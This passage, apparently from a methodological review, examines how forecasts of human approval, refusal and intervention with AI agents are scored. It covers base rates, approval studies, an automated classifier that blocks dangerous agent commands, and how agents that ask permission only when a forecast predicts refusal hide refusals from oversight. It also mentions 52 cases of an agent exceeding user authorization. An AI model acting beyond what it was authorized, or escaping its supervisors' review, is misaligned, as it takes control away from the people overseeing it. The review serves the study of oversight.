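Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, applied this reasoning to 12 behavioral studies reconstructed from *Twin-2K-500*. The twins could reproduce average effects but provided little information about which individuals differed from the average. They then tried a study of what Democrats and Republicans believe about each other, a more favorable case because a person's party bears directly on the answers. Newer models and richer information improved some of the results but did not reliably reduce the number of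 people needed. With few real answers, the gains in precision were often unstable, partly because the weight for the adjustment also has to be estimated from the same small sample.

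## Judging AI predictions of human approval and intervention

Some AI systems predict how the person supervising an AI agent will respond when it tries to take an action, such as running a command or filling in a web form. The supervisor may approve the action, refuse it or take over. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks its user for permission before it runs commands or changes files. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

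If people approve 97% of prompts, a forecaster who gives every prompt a 97% chance of approval has a Brier score of 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.029, which is a skill of 88% relative to always forecasting 50%. The forecast is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, because it gives the same 97% to a harmless command and one that would delete a database. Predicting that each response will match the last one does worse, and is right only 94% of the time if refusals are scattered at random.

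### What a score near 97% can hide

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 prompts have some warning feature, perhaps that the command can't be undone. The user refuses 120 of those 200 and 180 of the other 9,800. Here is a forecaster who knows these frequencies, next to the constant forecast:

| | Constant 97% | Uses the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.0% | 97.4% |
| Brier score | 0.0291 | 0.0225 |
| Skill against a coin flip | 88% | 91% |
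| Skill against the constant | 0% | 23% |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.0066 |
| Refusals caught | 0 of 300 | 120 of 300 |
| Alarms that were right | no alarms | 60% |

The two forecasters barely differ in the first three rows but separate in the last four. Someone who saw only the first three might take the constant's 97% as evidence of a detailed model of the user. They might also dismiss the other forecaster for gaining only 0.4 points of accuracy, although it catches 40% of the refusals and its alarms are right 20 times as often as random ones. About 1,500 independent prompts would be enough to detect the gain in Brier score, but only about 45 of them would be refusals.

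Even the second forecaster may have no information specific to this user, since most people might refuse the same commands. To test whether it does, the reference forecast should include the user's own approval rate and how often other people approve each kind of action.

### The approval rate depends on the question

When Claude Code presents a plan instead of a single command, users reject it 39% of the time. The best constant forecast is right only 61% of the time, and its skill against a coin flip is 5%. Mixing plans and permission prompts in one test creates apparent skill, much as pooling people does. In a test with 950 permission prompts and 50 plans, a forecaster who knew only whether each question was a prompt or a plan would have 13% skill against the overall approval rate, but no skill within either kind.

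In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents, users interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns but pushed back on its work after about 46% of prompts. A forecast that users never interrupt would therefore be right about 95% of the time, and a forecast that they never push back about 54%.

The approval rate can also change over time. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put it at 93%. If both figures measure the same thing, the Brier score of a constant forecast fell from 0.065 to 0.029, even though the forecast became no more informative.

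### Predicting when people step in

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents, and 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they requested (51%). All three concern the agent's work, so a forecaster has to judge that work as well as the developer.

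Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people who each did 20 web tasks with an agent's help. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, and each person chose the other ten. At every step, a model had to predict whether the person would intervene. The test set had 251 steps, and people intervened at 37 of them:

| Forecast | Accuracy | Interventions caught | Alarms that were right |
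|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervenes | 85.3% | 0% | no alarms |
| Always intervenes | 14.7% | 100% | 14.7% |
| GPT-4o | 74.1% | 21.6% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.1% | 43.2% | 21.3% |
| Gemma 27B, before training | 23.9% | 91.9% | 15.4% |
| Gemma 27B, after training | 85.3% | 21.6% | 50.0% |

The paper's main result is an improvement of 61 to 63 points in accuracy over the untrained models. Training raised the accuracy of Gemma, an open model from Google, from 23.9% to 85.3%, but always predicting that the person won't intervene also scores 85.3%. By accuracy alone, the trained model is no better than this constant forecast.

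The trained Gemma raised 16 alarms, eight right and eight wrong, so its accuracy was the same as if it had raised none. Sixteen random alarms would have caught two or three interventions on average, and would have caught eight or more less than once in 1,000 tries. GPT-4o also caught eight interventions but raised 44 alarms to do so. The trained model therefore does have some information about when people intervene, though the steps come from a small group of people and are not independent.

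Guo and colleagues left out a group of users who never intervened, on the grounds that there was nothing to predict. Excluding users based on their outcomes makes the constant forecast look weaker than it would be for all users. They also score timing, but only relative to actual interventions, so the score does not penalize false alarms in tasks where nobody intervened.

A live agent then used the trained model to ask for help only when the model predicted an intervention. Sixteen people rated this agent 36.8% higher on average than an earlier group had rated a version without the model. But they may have rated it higher only because it interrupted them less. The right comparison would be an agent that asked equally often at random moments.

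*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) compares three models of when people intervene to take control of a robot. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks, and took control when they thought it was failing. The first model intervenes at random at the human rate, the second when the robot's latest action is poor, and the third when the robot's progress has stalled over recent steps.

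| Model | Alarms that were right | Interventions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Poor latest action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Stalled progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |

The progress model's alarms are right twice as often as random ones and catch seven times as many interventions. But these figures imply that the model is right on only about 73% of steps, while always forecasting no intervention would be right on about 92%. Teegavarapu and colleagues tuned the model for F1 instead of accuracy. They seem to have tuned and tested it on the same held-out data, but with so few settings, this probably inflated the results only slightly. They did not test a persistence forecast, which would be hard to beat if the target includes every step of a takeover, because a person who has control now will usually have it a moment later.

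The researchers also had each model stand in for a human supervisor while robots learned with six different methods, then ranked the methods by success. The progress model gave exactly the same ranking as four real supervisors. A simulated supervisor can evidently be useful even when more than four in five of its alarms are wrong.

### Predicting what people allow and choose

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) asked people in the US whether an imaginary assistant could share particular data, such as a passport number or a list of favorite films. The analysis covers 7,563 decisions by 181 people, who allowed 69% of the requests. The best model was right 85.1% of the time. When it had only the person's demographics and attitudes, it was right about 67% of the time, slightly less often than if it had always predicted "allow". Adding the person's decisions on one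 to four past queries raised that to 78%.

This gain could come from learning who is generous and who is cautious. The study reports no personal baseline, and accuracy was highest for people whose decisions were most consistent. The test also kept only the answers "always share" and "never share". More than half of all answers were a "yes" or "no" with a request to be asked again next time, and those are probably the hardest to predict. A working system could not know in advance which requests to leave out.

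When the model predicted only the 26% of requests it was most confident about, its accuracy rose to 94.4%. But the reference forecast, "always allow", may also be more accurate on those requests, so its accuracy needs to be recalculated on the same 26%.

*DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that writes reports on scientific literature. Over five weeks, 19 computer science researchers chose queries and ticked the ones they wanted from up to eight proposed actions, such as adding a section on datasets, giving 8,103 choices in total. The test used each person's latest queries, where people picked 68% of the proposed actions.

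The score was macro-F1, the average of the F1 for picked proposals and the F1 for rejected ones. "Always picked" is right 68% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.40, so the high base rate can't inflate the result. These are the main scores, all but the first two from OpenAI's GPT-5:

| Forecast | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.497 |
| Simple word-based classifier | 0.551 |
| GPT-5 without seeing the query | 0.502 |
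| GPT-5 without seeing the proposed action | 0.444 |
| GPT-5 with everyone's past choices | 0.614 |
| GPT-5 with the person's own selection rates | 0.592 |
| GPT-5 with the person's own past choices | 0.683 |

The person's own past choices helped most. The same number of examples drawn from all users scored only 0.600, so the gain depends on the examples being the person's own. The gain also reflects more than the person's approval rate. Adding the person's chosen research papers to their past choices lowered the score to 0.582, and replacing their past choices with rules people wrote about their own preferences gave 0.603.

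Five months later, 18 of the researchers chose again for four of their earlier queries. Their new choices predicted the old ones with a macro-F1 of 0.672, and GPT-5 scored 0.664 on the same cases. Individual consistency ranged from 0.434 to 0.945. GPT-5 fell furthest short of people's own consistency on some of the most consistent people, so it had missed stable preferences that more data or a better model might capture. Balepur and colleagues also found that some people had changed their minds for good reasons, such as wanting solutions instead of new insights.

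### Agreement about when an agent should ask

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) contains 156 short scenarios, each with a user's instruction, some context and an agent's proposed action. A model must choose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Three computer science students labeled every scenario, and at least two of them agreed on 149. Ten models matched the majority label 50.6% to 73.4% of the time. Always choosing to act would match it 46.3% of the time, and always asking for permission 47.7%.

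Much of the difference in how well models agree with the annotators comes from how often they choose to act. The best model's rate of acting was within two percentage points of the annotators', while the worst model's was 20 points higher. Ranking the models by how close their rates are to the annotators' gives nearly the same order as ranking them by agreement, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. The rate of acting doesn't explain all of the difference, since Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Luna both acted 12.7 points too often but matched the annotators on 65.5% and 60.0% of scenarios, respectively.

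The base rate is also hard to beat on the Brier score. Pochampally asked each model five times and compared the frequencies of its answers with the annotators' vote shares. The models scored between 0.336 and 0.648. A forecaster who gave every scenario the annotators' overall vote shares would score about 0.38, better than nine of the ten models. This is partly because a model usually gives the same answer all five times, which counts as a forecast of near certainty even where the annotators disagreed. Equivalent wordings of the question changed how often one model acted by up to 52.5 percentage points, so a change in wording alone can also move a model toward the annotators' rate.

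To test whether a predictor must attend to the right things to agree with the annotators, Pochampally wrote a keyword rule after seeing the benchmark. The rule looks for phrases that suggest missing information and then for risky words. It matched the annotators on 69.1% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the models achieved. The benchmark also contains 48 pairs of scenarios that differ in one feature, such as whether the user can undo the action. The rule's answer changed in the expected direction in only nine pairs, compared with 22 to 34 for the models.

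These pairs are a good way to find out what a forecaster uses, but a larger change in its forecasts is not always better. The annotators' votes moved in the expected direction in only 20 pairs. When the user had not requested the action, the models' rate of acting fell by 78 to 100 points, while the annotators' share of "act" votes fell by only 28. A model that forecasts these annotators well should change its probabilities about as much as they changed their votes.

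### What supervisors do and what they should do

DelegationBench tests models on whether an agent should act and scores their answers by agreement with three people's judgments. What a supervisor will do is a different question, and it can have the opposite answer.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, in which an automated classifier reviews actions in the user's place, blocked 89% of the same commands. As a forecast of what the testers would do, auto mode's decisions were right only 23% of the time, while "always approves" was right 86% of the time. But a careful supervisor should block all of these commands, and by that standard auto mode was right 89% of the time and "always approves" was never right.

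Anthropic ran this test to support its own product, and the testers knew that nothing they did could harm a real project. People may be more careful with their own code. Still, the test shows why a report has to say whether a forecast is judged against what people do or against the right answer. The blocking rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so a forecaster of behavior should use the prompt's position in the session, even though the right answer doesn't depend on it.

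A model trained on people's decisions also learns their mistakes. In the study of data permissions, when participants wrongly thought a task needed certain data, they shared it 78% of the time. A model that predicted their decisions perfectly would reproduce these mistakes. To measure a model's judgment, researchers need labels from another source, such as experts with time to examine each case or records of which decisions caused harm.

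Such labels are scarce because dangerous actions are rare. In its earlier post, Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorized. The classifier missed 17% of them, but with so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

### When the system acts on its own predictions

So far, the supervisor's response to every prompt is on record. But if an agent uses a forecast to decide when to ask, the data won't include the refusals it would have received when it didn't ask. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) calls this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes can be observed. Medical researchers have studied a version of it since the 1980s. The problem arises there because doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients they already suspect are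 ill. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge keeps someone in jail before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have come to court.

Suppose the agent in the first example asks for approval only for the 200 actions with the warning feature. It sees 120 refusals and 80 approvals, and never learns that the user would have refused 180 of the other 9,800 actions. The observed approval rate falls from 97% to 40%, although the user's behavior has not changed. If the log counts every action without a prompt as approved, the forecaster appears to catch all the refusals instead of 40% of them, and its Brier score appears to be 0.005 instead of 0.0225.

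Retraining on such a log makes the problem worse, because the model learns to predict that people never refuse the actions it doesn't ask about. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple example in which every case observed after deployment has the same outcome. Fitting the model to those cases alone pushes its parameter to the highest value allowed.

One solution is for the agent to keep asking for approval on a random sample of actions, whatever the forecast. If it asks about 5% of the 9,800 unflagged actions, it will get about nine refusals, and multiplying by 20 gives an estimate of 180 refusals among all 9,800. This estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 60, but it is unbiased if people answer the sampled prompts as they would have answered the rest. Later objections, such as a user undoing the agent's work, are also informative, but they are a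 different outcome from refusals and have a different base rate.

Selection already affects the 97% approval rate. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set a rule that lets the agent run some commands without asking. They probably would have approved these commands, so the approval rate for all actions may be higher than the rate for the remaining prompts.

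Refusals also depend on what the agent does, so a forecaster tested on records of one agent may fail with another. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) tested simulated users built from 89 recorded coding sessions. Its simulator and an existing one that follows a script of the user's messages reproduced single replies about equally well, scoring 53.2 and 51.3 out of 100 for similarity. The researchers then ran two new agents, one told to repeat the actions the real user had objected to and one told to avoid them, and compared how much of the work each completed and how many messages it needed. The agent told to avoid those actions won 66.3% of comparisons when the new simulator played the user. With the scripted simulator it won 55.6%, which was not significantly better than chance. This test shows that the new simulator reacts to a change in the expected direction, but because the real users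 never saw the new agents, it doesn't show whether the simulator reacts as those users would.
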